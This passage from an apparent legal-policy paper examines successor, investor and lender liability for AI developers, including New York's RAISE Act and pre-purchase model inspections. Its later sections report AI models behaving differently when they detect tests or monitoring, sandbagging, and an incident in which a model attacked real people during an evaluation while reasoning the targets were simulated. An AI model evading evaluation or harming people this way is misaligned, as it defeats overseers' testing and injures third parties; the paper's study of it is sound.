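Google was an unusual defendant because it had employed the founders and supplied the start-up for over a year before the deal. A company with no such history that licensed a model and hired its makers only after the harm would probably have got out of the case at this stage. Plaintiffs may also decide that the larger company is not worth suing. The Kentucky Attorney General sued Character Technologies and its founders but not Google, and the start-up is now bankrupt.

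### New York's transfer clause

The first RAISE bill, the New York State Assembly version of March 2025, came closest to containing a successor clause written for AI. It regulated "large developers" that had trained costly frontier models. A company that bought such a model without training one would have fallen outside that definition, so the drafters added a clause for buyers. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient became the large developer "after such transfer".

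The clause would have required the buyer to maintain a safety protocol, keep test records and report incidents from the day of the transfer, but it would not have made the buyer liable for harm the model had already caused. The clause also applied only if the seller kept no rights to the model. A developer could therefore have avoided it by keeping a licence to its own model, and a licence-and-hire deal would never have triggered it.

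A tougher provision in the March bill would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and impose joint and several liability on affiliated companies that had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, if that structure would frustrate recovery. Legislators removed the provision before passing the bill in June 2025 but kept the transfer clause, as the text of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) shows.

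Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. On March 27, 2026, she signed the amending law, which repealed the whole text, including the transfer clause. The original Act was due to take effect on March 19, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), so the clause was in effect for eight days at most. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither reason is specific to transfers.

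The new law relies instead on the disclosure statement that large frontier developers must file whenever a model changes owners. If the company is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it or did so in the previous five years. That record would help a victim or an agency find the people who profited from a sale. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

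Repealing the transfer clause also reopened the gap it had closed. The New York State Legislature counts as frontier developers only those who have trained a frontier model or started to, so a company that buys one and merely runs it does not seem to qualify. Fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold in New York, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that later modifications also count in California. But New York's definition refers to computing power that the person "has used", so a buyer could argue that the computing power the seller used does not count. A successor statute that relied on these definitions would miss some buyers unless it restored the transfer clause.

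### Company, weights or revenue

Superfund can attach liability to a piece of land because land stays where it is and public records show who owns it. A model has no fixed location, and its owner can copy, delete or alter it. A drafter must therefore choose whether liability follows the company that caused the harm, the weights that caused it, or the money made from those weights.

Making liability follow the company is the easiest rule to administer, because courts already know how to identify the buyer of a business and victims have one defendant to sue. Its weakness is that another company can take the valuable parts of a business without buying it, as the licence-and-hire deals show.

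If liability followed the model's weights, it would reach a buyer who took nothing else, but it would also reach the wrong people. If the start-up had sold copies to ten companies, all ten would be liable for deaths that occurred before they bought, and under joint and several liability any one of them could have to pay all the damages. The hospitals would be liable too, because they hold copies. A drafter could limit the rule to those with the right to resell the model, as New York's 2025 clause did.

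Deleting a dangerous model may be the safest thing a buyer can do, but if liability applied only to current owners of the weights, deletion would also cancel the victims' claims. The statute should therefore fix liability for past harm on the day of purchase. A buyer could also train a new model on the old one's outputs, which is called distillation, and then delete the original, leaving a model with none of the old weights. New York legislators have tried to define when one model derives from another. Their 2025 bill counted some distilled models as frontier models, but the 2026 law dropped that wording.

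If liability followed revenue, everyone who profits from the model would share the damages. This fits the reasoning in *Ray v. Alad*, where the new company was profiting from the old one's reputation. But it is hard to measure what one licensed model earns inside a search engine, and a model used only internally may have no revenue. If Google never used Character.AI's technology in its products, as it maintained, it would have owed nothing under this rule.

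The price of the deal is a better measure, because both sides know it on the day they sign. Suppose the technology company pays the hospital start-up $40 million for a licence and its staff. The start-up distributes the money to its investors and keeps $10 million in assets. Victims could have collected $50 million before the deal, but now they can collect only $10 million. If the technology company is liable for up to the $40 million it paid, victims can again collect $50 million. A price cap stops the deal from making the judgment-proof problem worse, but it doesn't make anybody face the full $1 billion.

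| Deal | Liability follows the company | Liability follows the weights | Liability up to the price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the whole business | Buyer owes in full | Buyer owes in full | Buyer owes up to the price |
| Purchase of weights alone | Buyer owes nothing | Buyer owes in full | Buyer owes up to the price |
| Licence and hire | Licensee owes nothing, unless the statute counts the deal as a purchase | Licensee owes in full if it receives the weights | Licensee owes up to the price |
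| Fine-tuning a freely available model | Fine-tuner owes nothing | Fine-tuner may owe in full | Fine-tuner owes nothing |

The best approach is probably to make anyone who buys the business fully liable, count licence-and-hire deals as buying the business, and make anyone who buys only the model's rights liable up to the price paid. Hospitals, ordinary customers and most fine-tuners would not inherit liability. A company could still hire the team without a licence and without inheriting liability, which may be acceptable because the start-up would keep sole rights to its technology.

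### Whether start-ups could still find buyers

One objection to a rule this broad is that it would stop start-ups from being sold, or leave only the largest firms able to buy them, because smaller buyers could not pay a large inherited claim. Founders would then have fewer bidders, and the largest companies would grow even larger.

The arithmetic does not fully support this. Suppose courts would award the hospital victims $250 million, a quarter of the harm. With a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the large technology company expects to pay $5 million. A smaller buyer with $100 million in assets after the purchase can lose at most that amount, so it expects to pay $2 million. On expected cost alone, the smaller company can offer more. This is a defect in the rule because it favours buyers who could not pay the victims in full, but it is the opposite of what the objectors fear.

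They are right about other costs. A 2 per cent chance of losing everything may frighten a small buyer's lenders, while the large company could easily absorb a $250 million award. The largest AI firms can also test a model better than an outsider. As Choi's theory suggests, buyers who cannot tell safe targets from unsafe ones will offer less for both, so the firms that can would win more of the safe ones.

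Present law, though, already favours the largest buyers. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia made all five of the deals in the table, with no successor rule to deter smaller rivals. These are the best-known deals, so they overstate how often the largest companies win. Start-ups can still be buyers, as Cognition was when it bought the rest of Windsurf, but a rule requiring weeks of safety checks might have stopped it from moving so quickly.

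The *Garcia* ruling offers weak evidence against the objection that the threat of liability discourages deals. In March 2025 Insurance Journal suggested that companies might think twice about licence-and-hire deals if Google failed to get out of the case. The judge kept Google in the case that May, yet Google agreed its Windsurf deal in July and Nvidia agreed its Groq deal in December. The evidence is weak because the ruling rested on Google's conduct before the deal, and because the maker of a coding tool or chips is less likely to face claims over deaths than the maker of a chatbot for teenagers.

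A legislature worried about competition could cap the liability of smaller buyers at the purchase price. If a small company bought the hospital start-up for $50 million, it would expect to pay 2 per cent of $50 million, or $1 million, which is what the start-up expected to pay on its own. The sale would then change neither the expected bill nor the most that victims could collect. A drafter should count affiliates' revenue when deciding which buyers are small, as the state AI laws do, or large companies would buy through small subsidiaries to get the cap.

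## Deciding whether investors and lenders should share the liability

A successor rule makes whoever takes over the hospital start-up's business liable. But investors and lenders paid to build that business, and some took a profit and left before the first patient died. If they owed part of the damages, founders would feel pressure to be careful years before any sale, and even if they never sold. Economists have argued since the 1990s over whether that pressure makes accidents rarer or more common. Much depends on how much the funder can see of the company's conduct and on which side needs the deal more.

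### What funders can lose now

Say a venture fund paid $4 million for a fifth of the hospital start-up and received $10 million when the start-up sold its business and closed. The fund can never lose more than the $4 million it invested, but it may have to give back the $10 million. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, explain that state law generally lets people with claims against a dissolved company recover from its former shareholders, up to the amount each received, for three to five years. The patients died six months after the sale, so their families could pursue the fund and the other owners. A family bereaved in the sixth year would get nothing, and by then the fund may also have paid out its money and closed.

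While the start-up is running, the fund usually has a seat on the board. It votes on budgets and on who runs the company, so it could insist on more testing.

Large technology companies often take minority stakes in AI developers and also sell them cloud computing. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, had given the cloud companies some consultation and control rights, along with sensitive technical information. Such a company can lose its stake, and victims can also sue it over its own conduct, as Megan Garcia sued Google. In December 2025 the estate of a woman killed by her son sued Microsoft and OpenAI. The complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release of a ChatGPT model despite knowing that OpenAI had cut short the safety testing.

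A lender has no vote and can normally lose only its loan. If it has security over the company's property, it is paid from that property before injured people, who share what is left with ordinary creditors. It influences the company through the conditions of the loan. The 2021 draft of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* cites evidence that banks write loans requiring borrowers to carry out environmental audits, disclose incidents and repair damage.

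Public shareholders have the least power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Someone who bought ten shares can lose $830 and has no practical say in how the company tests its models.

### Why charging a lender can backfire

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, modelled a company run by an owner who has too little money to pay for a serious accident. The lender cannot see how careful the owner is. An accident bankrupts the company and leaves the owner with nothing, so the owner's financial reason to take care is the money they keep if no accident happens. A lender that is liable for accidents charges more for the loan, which reduces the amount the owner keeps.

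Let *I* be the loan, *D* the damages the lender would owe after a disaster, and *p* the probability of one. If a disaster wipes out the loan, and competition leaves lenders just breaking even, the borrower must promise to repay

*R* = (*I* + *p* × *D*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose the hospital start-up borrows $10 million and will be worth $50 million if its model causes no disaster. With a 2 per cent chance of disaster and no liability, the lender asks for $10.2 million back and the founders keep $39.8 million. If the lender would owe the whole $1 billion after a disaster, it asks for $30.6 million back and the founders keep $19.4 million. The founders then have about half as much to lose, so they take less care, and the higher risk pushes the repayment up again. If the lender would owe more than $1.95 billion, the start-up could not promise enough to get a loan.

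Pitchford therefore favoured partial liability. Boyer and Laffont (1995) explain in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* that accidents in this model are least likely when the liability equals everything the owner has. Below that level the owner risks less than it could, and above it the lender passes the excess back as a higher charge. Pitchford found that requiring owners to invest a minimum amount of their own money would be as efficient, although victims might collect less from the lender.

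Boyer and Laffont object that Pitchford's model takes the owner's wealth as given. If the law let people own a hazardous business only when they could pay for an accident, compensating victims would no longer conflict with preventing accidents. But few founders could pay for a $1 billion disaster, so Pitchford's assumption that the owner is poor fits them reasonably well.

### Why it can also work

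Pitchford assumed that lenders compete until they make no profit. Balkenborg (1997), in *Bargaining power and the impact of lender liability for environmental damages*, assumed that the lender has more bargaining power than the borrower and got nearly the opposite result. In that case, society does better if the lender shares the liability, and it is often best to set the liability higher than the harm.

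The hospital start-up's loan shows why. Suppose only one lender will make the loan, and it demands $40 million, leaving the founders $10 million. If the lender is liable for the full $1 billion, its expected profit is $9.2 million. Suppose also that cutting its demand to $30 million would double what the founders have to lose and make them careful enough to halve the risk. The liable lender would make the cut because its expected profit would rise to $9.7 million. The same cut would lower the expected profit of a lender with no liability by about $9.5 million, so that lender would keep demanding $40 million.

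Liability lowered the founders' stake from $39.8 million to $19.4 million when lenders competed, but raised it from $10 million to $20 million when one lender dominated. Pitchford accepted in a 2001 reply that a creditor's bargaining power weakens the perverse effect of lender liability. For AI, this suggests that investor liability would do the most good at developers with few funding offers, and might do harm at small developers that many funds want to back.

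*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* cites Heyes (1996) and Shavell (1997) as predicting that lender liability leads to more care, but Shavell's paper, *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, is about employers. Its example is a nuclear plant operator who would earn $50,000 elsewhere and can cause hundreds of millions of dollars in harm, but whose worst punishment is usually dismissal. The plant might pay the operator $70,000 so that there is more to lose. Shavell adds that the best wage for society might be $120,000, because the extra pay is a cost to the plant but only a transfer within society. By the same logic, a liable investor with more bargaining power than the founders would leave them a larger stake than an investor with no liability would, but a smaller one than the public would want.

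A lender can also encourage care by responding to small accidents. Lewis and Sappington (2001), in a comment also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, dropped the assumption that every accident bankrupts the company. A lender can then charge more after a minor spill and less after a year without one, which can produce the ideal level of care. For the hospital start-up, an investor could release money in stages, depending on how many wrong approvals pharmacists had caught. This approach works only if the borrower cannot hide small accidents and the care that prevents small accidents also prevents large ones. An AI developer might satisfy neither condition, because it controls its own logs and because work that reduces everyday errors may do nothing about a model that deceives its testers.

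### How much the funder can see

*Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (Boyer and Laffont 1994, published in a journal in 1997) studies what happens when a bank can see only some things about a company. The company has no money of its own, and its early spending on safety makes a later disaster less likely.

If the bank can see both the company's profits and its safety work, making the bank fully liable leads to the right amount of lending and care. The judges in *Fleet Factors* reasoned as if banks could see both. If the bank cannot see profits, the company can keep some of them for itself. The bank ignores that money when deciding whether to lend, although society should count it, so a fully liable bank lends too little.

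Lender liability works less well when the bank can't see how much safety work the company does. The company has nothing left to take after a disaster, so the bank can encourage care only by paying the company for a good result, which reduces the bank's return. A fully liable bank turns down too many projects and still encourages too little care at the ones it funds. Partial liability can do better, but sometimes a share large enough to make the bank pay for care is also large enough to stop it from lending. Boyer and Laffont suggest adding a subsidy in those cases.

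An investor can check some of the care an AI developer takes, such as whether it ran a standard set of tests and how much it spends on security, but not how hard its staff looked for dangerous behaviour. Hutchinson and van ’t Veld (2005), in *Extended liability for environmental accidents*, modelled a company with both visible and hidden care. Extending liability to the company's business partners made them count the full cost of accidents but did not produce the best level of care. Regulating the visible care directly, without extended liability, worked better. Using both distorted the company's incentives further.

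That result weakens the case for making funders share the liability when a regulator already knows which precautions to require. Weil would find it less troubling, because he thinks nobody yet knows which safety rules to write for AI.

The evidence from pollution supports the view that making lenders liable leads their borrowers to take more care. The current version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* shows that when Congress protected lenders from liability in 1996, their borrowers cut investment in pollution control. The 2021 draft found that pollution rose most at companies with heavy debts or weak finances, where a lender has most influence. Pitchford's model predicts instead that protecting lenders would have reduced pollution.

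Charging more for risk may not be enough to reduce it, though. *Priced Only When It Hurts* (Ongena, Qui and colleagues, 2026) found that lenders mostly ignored pollution risk in loan prices until American regulators began testing whether banks could survive a crisis. The affected banks then raised polluters' rates by about as much as they would after a credit downgrade of one or two notches, but emissions did not fall. This may be because the tests gave banks a reason to protect their capital but did not make them liable for cleanup costs.

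Liability might also make lenders too forgiving after an accident. *Environmental Risks: Should Banks Be Liable?* concludes that a liable bank is more willing to refinance the company that caused the damage. A founder who expects that refinancing has less reason to fear causing an accident.

### Making shareholders pay in proportion

Hansmann and Kraakman would end limited liability for injuries to outsiders. Each shareholder would owe a share of whatever the company could not pay:

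amount owed = *s* × (*L* − *A*)

where *s* is the fraction of the shares it owns, *L* the damages and *A* the company's assets. If the hospital start-up had stayed independent and owed $1 billion with $50 million in assets, the fund with a fifth of the shares would owe $190 million. Under joint and several liability it could owe the whole $950 million. With proportional liability, an investor can estimate its exposure without finding out how rich the other owners are.

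Like Shavell, they argue that limited liability leads to too little care and too many dangerous businesses. They add that borrowing makes both problems worse, since less of the owners' money is at stake. They concede that a shareholder can still escape liability through personal bankruptcy, and that the choice between the two systems depends on facts that are hard to establish. They conclude that defenders of limited liability now have the burden of proof. David Leebron, another law professor, shared many of their doubts but still judged limited liability efficient for both private and public companies.

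Joseph Grundfest of Stanford replied in 1992 that investors would avoid the rule by selling shares in dangerous companies to holders whom courts could not reach. A model by James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman, which Boyer and Laffont describe, predicts a similar pattern among companies that do business together. When retailers owe what a bankrupt manufacturer cannot pay, poor retailers tend to buy from poor manufacturers, and rich retailers pay more to deal with rich ones. Under investor liability, the most dangerous AI start-ups might be financed by the funds least able to pay damages.

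Hou (2023), in *Limited Liability*, raises an objection similar to Ramakrishnan's, that full liability keeps a company too small when outsiders gain a lot from it, so limited liability can be better for society. As competition increases, each company's size matters less and full liability becomes the better rule. By this reasoning, a legislature would hold the owners liable if their company sold one of many similar chatbots, but limit liability for the owners of a near-monopoly.

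Hou also describes how victims fare under the present rule. Manville, an asbestos manufacturer, faced more than 16,500 lawsuits when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Its shareholders owed nothing personally. The company set up a fund of more than $2 billion, but by 2019 the fund was paying successful claimants 5.1 per cent of what they were due.

Collecting the money would be a serious problem for a large public company. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value after its first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. If the company caused $1 trillion more harm than it could pay for, someone with ten shares would owe about $555. Most savers could afford that, but a court would have to find millions of them, many abroad, and some claims would cost more to collect than they were worth.

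### Bank shareholders who paid twice

American bank shareholders once faced a limited version of this rule, called double liability. From the 1860s until the 1930s, shareholders in a failed national bank could owe a second payment, up to the face value of their shares, towards the bank's debts. State-chartered banks followed state law, and only some states imposed double liability, so economists can compare banks with and without it.

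Benjamin Esty found in 1998 that banks under stricter liability rules held fewer risky assets and were less likely to add more as their net worth fell. Limited liability does the most damage when net worth is low, because owners with little left to lose gain the most from a gamble. Richard Grossman found in 2001 that double liability reduced risk-taking in ordinary times but not during widespread financial distress.

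Felipe Aldunate and three co-authors later compared about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had limited liability got into serious trouble 29 per cent more often than banks whose shareholders were liable for more. This conflicts with Grossman's finding about hard times, but it is more convincing because nearby banks faced similar local conditions. The study also used national banks, which had the same rules everywhere, as a check.

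These are the best data on what happens when owners owe more than they invested, and they are evidence against the claim that small shareholders cannot influence a company. But a second payment equal to the face value of the shares was large compared with a typical bank's losses. If investors had put $20 million into the hospital start-up, double liability would add only $20 million towards the cost of a $1 billion disaster.

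### When it pays not to look

A legislature that makes investors liable only if they have influence over a company gives them a reason to avoid having any. Banks faced this problem after *Fleet Factors*, and the complaint against Microsoft shows how it could arise in AI. A cloud company with the right to approve a developer's releases can stop a dangerous one, but if it approves a release that causes harm, victims have a reason to sue it. Its lawyers may advise it to give up that right.

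Courts and legislatures have tried several tests, and others are possible. The table shows how each would treat three funders of the same developer.

| Who is liable | Fund with 20 per cent and a board seat | Cloud company with 10 per cent and no vote | Bank | Easiest way to avoid liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who made the safety decisions | Usually exempt | Exempt unless it reviews releases | Exempt | Leave safety to the founders |
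| Anyone who could have influenced them | Liable | Probably liable, because it supplies the computing | Liable if the loan gives it a say | Give up rights and ask fewer questions |
| Anyone with a board seat or safety reports | Liable | Liable if it receives reports | Liable if it receives reports | Refuse the seat and the reports |
| Anyone with 5 per cent of the shares | Liable | Liable | Exempt | Buy less, or lend instead |

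Holding investors and lenders liable only if they actually made the company's decisions does the least to discourage oversight. In *Kelley v. Tiscornia*, a 1993 case that Boyer and Laffont discuss, a bank had influenced matters ranging from the approval of outside consultants to the replacement of the borrower's chief executive. The court still held that the bank was not liable, partly because it feared that banks would otherwise stop helping troubled companies. Under this test, an investor can push for safety with little legal risk, but it would not be liable for ignoring the issue either.

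Tests based on influence or information are worse because they penalize investors for asking questions. The banks were right to argue this after 1990, even if they exaggerated the effect on lending.

A test based on the size of the stake would not discourage investors from looking for risks, because they would owe the same amount either way. If the threshold were 5 per cent, though, funds would buy 4.9 per cent, so the statute should add together the holdings of funds under one manager. Investors would also switch from shares to loans, so the statute should treat convertible notes, like Google's in Character Technologies, as if they had already converted.

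New York's RAISE bill on AI once included a joint-liability provision that could have made some investors liable, but legislators dropped it. The provision covered affiliates, which are normally companies under common control, so it might have applied to a parent company but probably not to a fund with a fifth of the shares.

The best rule for owners is probably to make anyone who held at least 5 per cent of the developer liable in proportion to their stake, up to what they received from the company or from selling its shares. This liability should last at least five years and cover only damages that the developer and any successor cannot pay. Partly owned start-ups would still find investors, since nobody could lose more than they had invested. The rule would matter most after a licence-and-hire deal or a closure, when the owners have the cash and no buyer has inherited the claims. New York's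 disclosure statement already lists such owners at large private developers, and a drafter could extend it to smaller ones.

Lenders need different treatment because they receive interest, not a share of the profits. A legislature could let injured people collect before secured lenders when a developer fails. Canadian courts did something similar in two bankruptcy cases around 1990, when they put environmental costs ahead of secured creditors. A lender's loss would then be limited to its loan, however closely it had supervised the borrower. Lenders would still charge risky developers more, so some of Pitchford's problem would remain, but the cap on their losses would limit the extra charge. The legislature should also specify, as Congress did in 1996, that asking for test results or requiring a developer to fix a fault does not make the lender liable.

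## Writing an inspection defence for AI models

Buyers of land inspect it partly because a proper inspection protects them from liability. A successor rule for AI could similarly reduce what a company owes for harm caused by the seller's copies of a model if the company examined the model before buying it and acted on what it found. Congress barely explained what "all appropriate inquiry" involved when it required it in 1986, but buyers of land now have a detailed procedure. Each step has a rough counterpart for AI models, though hardly any of these counterparts has a standard.

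### What a buyer of land has to do

The current federal regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Standards and Practices*, puts an "environmental professional" in charge of the inspection. A licensed engineer or geologist qualifies with three years of relevant experience, and anyone else qualifies with ten. This person looks for signs that hazardous substances have leaked on the site or might leak there.

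The work starts with government records of past spills, landfills and storage tanks. The regulation sets how far around the site to search, such as one mile for the worst listed sites and half a mile for leaking underground tanks. Old maps, aerial photographs and land-use records must go back to the first building or the first use of the land. The professional then walks the site, looks over the neighbouring properties and interviews the current owner and occupants. The professional may also need to interview former managers or employees, and the neighbours if the site is abandoned and trespassers may have used it. The buyer adds what it knows, including whether the price is lower than clean land would fetch.

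The professional signs a report giving an opinion on whether there are signs of contamination. The report must also list "data gaps", missing information that limits what the professional can conclude, and explain how much they matter. All the work must be done within the year before the purchase, and the interviews, site visit, signature, and searches of government records and cleanup liens must be done within the 180 days before it.

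Buyers usually order this work as a Phase I environmental site assessment under E1527-21, a standard from the standards body ASTM with the same time limits, according to National Law Review. In *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2022), EPA accepted E1527-21 as one way to comply and let buyers keep using the previous version for up to a year.

Phase I involves no digging. If it turns up warning signs, a consultant can carry out a Phase II assessment, taking soil and groundwater samples and sending them to a laboratory. The regulation allows sampling to fill data gaps but does not require it. Skipping it is risky after *BCW Associates*, in which even a clean report did not protect the buyer. Sampling also lets the consultant estimate the cleanup cost, which the buyer needs to negotiate the price.

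After the purchase, the buyer keeps its protection only if it stops leaks and cooperates with the cleanup. It must also answer the government's information requests and subpoenas, according to EPA's *Lender Liability and Applicability of All Appropriate Inquiries*. So a buyer with a flawless Phase I report can still lose its defence years later by ignoring a leaking drum.

### The same inspection for a model

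| Step for land | Step for a model | What is missing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government records of spills | Incident and complaint records | A public register to search |
| Signed professional opinion | Safety frameworks and system cards | An author independent of the seller |
| Interviews with managers and staff | Internal test results | Agreed tests and pass marks |
| Land-use history | Training-data and fine-tuning history | A standard format |
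| Phase II sampling | Outside testing | Licensed testers |
| Site visit | Access to the weights | A procedure that protects the seller |
| Continuing duties | Monitoring, warnings and repairs after closing | A statutory duty to do them |

California and New York make large frontier developers report serious incidents to the state, but the hospital start-up is far too small for either law to cover. Outside a few regulated fields such as medical devices, no American agency keeps a public register of AI failures. The buyer therefore depends on the seller's logs, and even the seller may not know what is in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. While collecting material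 for METR, an outside evaluator, the company later noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A buyer who relied on the first scan would have missed the fourth case, so an inspection rule should give the assessor access to the logs and make the seller explain how it searched them.

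Large developers publish a great deal about their models' risks. A system card is a developer's report on what a new model can do and how it behaved in testing. The one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 covers biological threats, hacking and resistance to hidden malicious instructions, and includes METR's findings (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes numbered claims, such as that the expected harm from known faults in its models' goals is low, and lists reasons why they might be wrong. An assessor could check those claims one by one. But the seller wrote them and chose what to redact, and no land buyer would accept that in place of an independent opinion. Companies the size of the hospital start-up need not publish anything similar.

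The law firm Reed Smith advises buyers to ask for testing logs, the findings of staff who tried to make the model misbehave, and internal messages about odd behaviour. Nobody has settled which tests a model should pass. In *Flying blind into the AI age* (September 2026), the Oxford researchers Osborne and Barez called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. The land rules suggest a partial answer to Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for risks. If the assessor had to report important missing tests as data gaps and say how much they mattered, skipping a test would also lower the price.

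Training history is the best-documented part of a model, mainly because of copyright lawsuits. A safety assessor would use the same records to answer different questions. For the hospital model, these might include whether the training data covered children and patients with kidney disease, whether later fine-tuning had weakened a safeguard, and which version each hospital was running.

For AI models, outside testing would take the place of a Phase II assessment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and METR test the most capable models, so the buyer of a small company would have to hire a private tester. No regulator has set the qualifications for someone who judges whether a model is safe to buy. Accredited firms certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers a company's procedures and is little evidence of how a given model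 behaves.

Testing can also cause harm, much as drilling through a buried drum can spread its contents. In a July 2026 security test at UK AISI, AI agents with internet access acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A statute should say that a buyer who orders a test pays for any harm it causes.

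An inspector who has the weights can read the model's internal signals and retrain it to bring out hidden behaviour. Sellers resist handing over the weights because the buyer may keep a copy if the deal collapses. Reed Smith proposes a contractual right to test the model before closing, under rules that protect the seller's secrets. The buyer's experts could work on the seller's computers, or the two sides could appoint a neutral tester. If the target's product runs on another company's model, the target has no weights to show.

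Reed Smith recommends that after closing, the company have a committee with power over model approvals, run regular attack tests, and set thresholds at which it must retrain the model. A buyer can ignore this advice. Some courts already expect a buyer that services the seller's old machines to warn their owners of dangers it knows about. A statute could go further and require the buyer to check the copies in use and warn customers. The hospital start-up's buyer had the customer list for six months before the patients died, and a warning in that time might have saved them.

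### What buyers check now

Law firms' guidance shows what lawyers tell clients to ask for, but not how often buyers ask or what they do with the answers.

In Bloomberg Government's *AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* (2026), three lawyers at Quarles & Brady reported a trend among buyers of AI companies, who were negotiating the right to walk away if an audit could not verify where a model came from or whether its licences were sound. More and more buyers also wanted a "pedigree log" of every dataset and round of fine-tuning. The lawyers traced this partly to *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case in which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay about $1.5 billion and destroy the disputed datasets. Their checklist covers lawful training data, licences, and the laws that apply to each part of the model, but includes no test of whether the model injures anyone.

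Reed Smith gives safety more space. It wants sellers of higher-risk systems to have tested for safety and bias, and its longest section is on sandbagging, when a developer or a model hides what the model can do. Even so, its list of what often decides an AI company's value includes only data provenance, intellectual property, regulatory compliance, people and governance.

Buyers seem to look hardest for problems that have already cost somebody money. This mildly supports the second step in the argument for successor liability, that buyers inspect when they will be liable. The Quarles & Brady lawyers add that the worst loss in these deals may be the model itself, if a court orders it destroyed. A drafter could use that fear by giving an agency the power to have a dangerous model withdrawn, whoever owned it. Buyers would then have a reason to check the model's safety even where they inherited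 no claims for damages.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike soil sampled by a consultant, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), written by UK AISI staff, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI auditing and monitoring were likely to change. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that overseers rely on were weakening. Some were weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The institute also found that models sometimes behaved differently when monitored, as the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

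A clean test result could therefore mean that the model is safe or that it behaved well because it recognised the test. Anthropic tried to measure this problem in Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal signals during automated audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the signals linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. An assessor needs that estimate to know how much to trust a good result.

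Reed Smith suggests that the seller promise that its models are unlikely to detect tests and change their behaviour in ways that undermine a safety assessment. Given Anthropic's figures, a careful seller of a leading model could hardly promise this without listing exceptions. A narrow model that only checks prescriptions is less likely to recognise a test, unless the start-up built it by fine-tuning a more general one. Inspection is therefore likely to work better on simple products than on the models that could do the most damage.

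One solution is to treat good and bad results differently. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the July incident at UK AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they used. When the researchers recreated the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. An inspection rule could likewise give a failed test more weight than a passed one, and prevent a seller from dismissing a failure on the ground that the model knew it was being tested.

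Records of real use are a better basis for a clean opinion. The start-up's model has already checked prescriptions in hospitals, and pharmacists have overruled some of its decisions. An assessor could compare the model's decisions with the pharmacists' and look for fatal drug combinations that the model approved. These records would not reveal a fault that has not yet appeared, and a new model has no such records. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. On that view, a legislature could refuse the defence to a buyer if assessors cannot monitor its model.

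### The Justice Department's terms for acquirers

American prosecutors already reward companies that look for wrongdoing in a business they have just bought. The deputy attorney general set out the terms in October 2023 in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Safe Harbor Policy*. If an acquirer reports crimes it discovers at the target within six months of closing, cooperates, and remedies the misconduct within a year, the department presumes that it will not prosecute the acquirer. Aggravating facts at the target do not count against the acquirer. Prosecutors can extend both deadlines, but a company that finds continuing or imminent harm must report it without waiting for the deadline. The policy excludes crimes that were already public and deals between related parties. An acquirer that skips due diligence or does not report what it finds faces what Monaco called "full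 successor liability".

Prosecutors had offered acquirers similar leniency in foreign-bribery cases since 2019, but the deadline was new. The American Conference Institute's *Practical Implications of the Department of Justice's M&A Safe Harbor Policy* calls the deadline restrictive.

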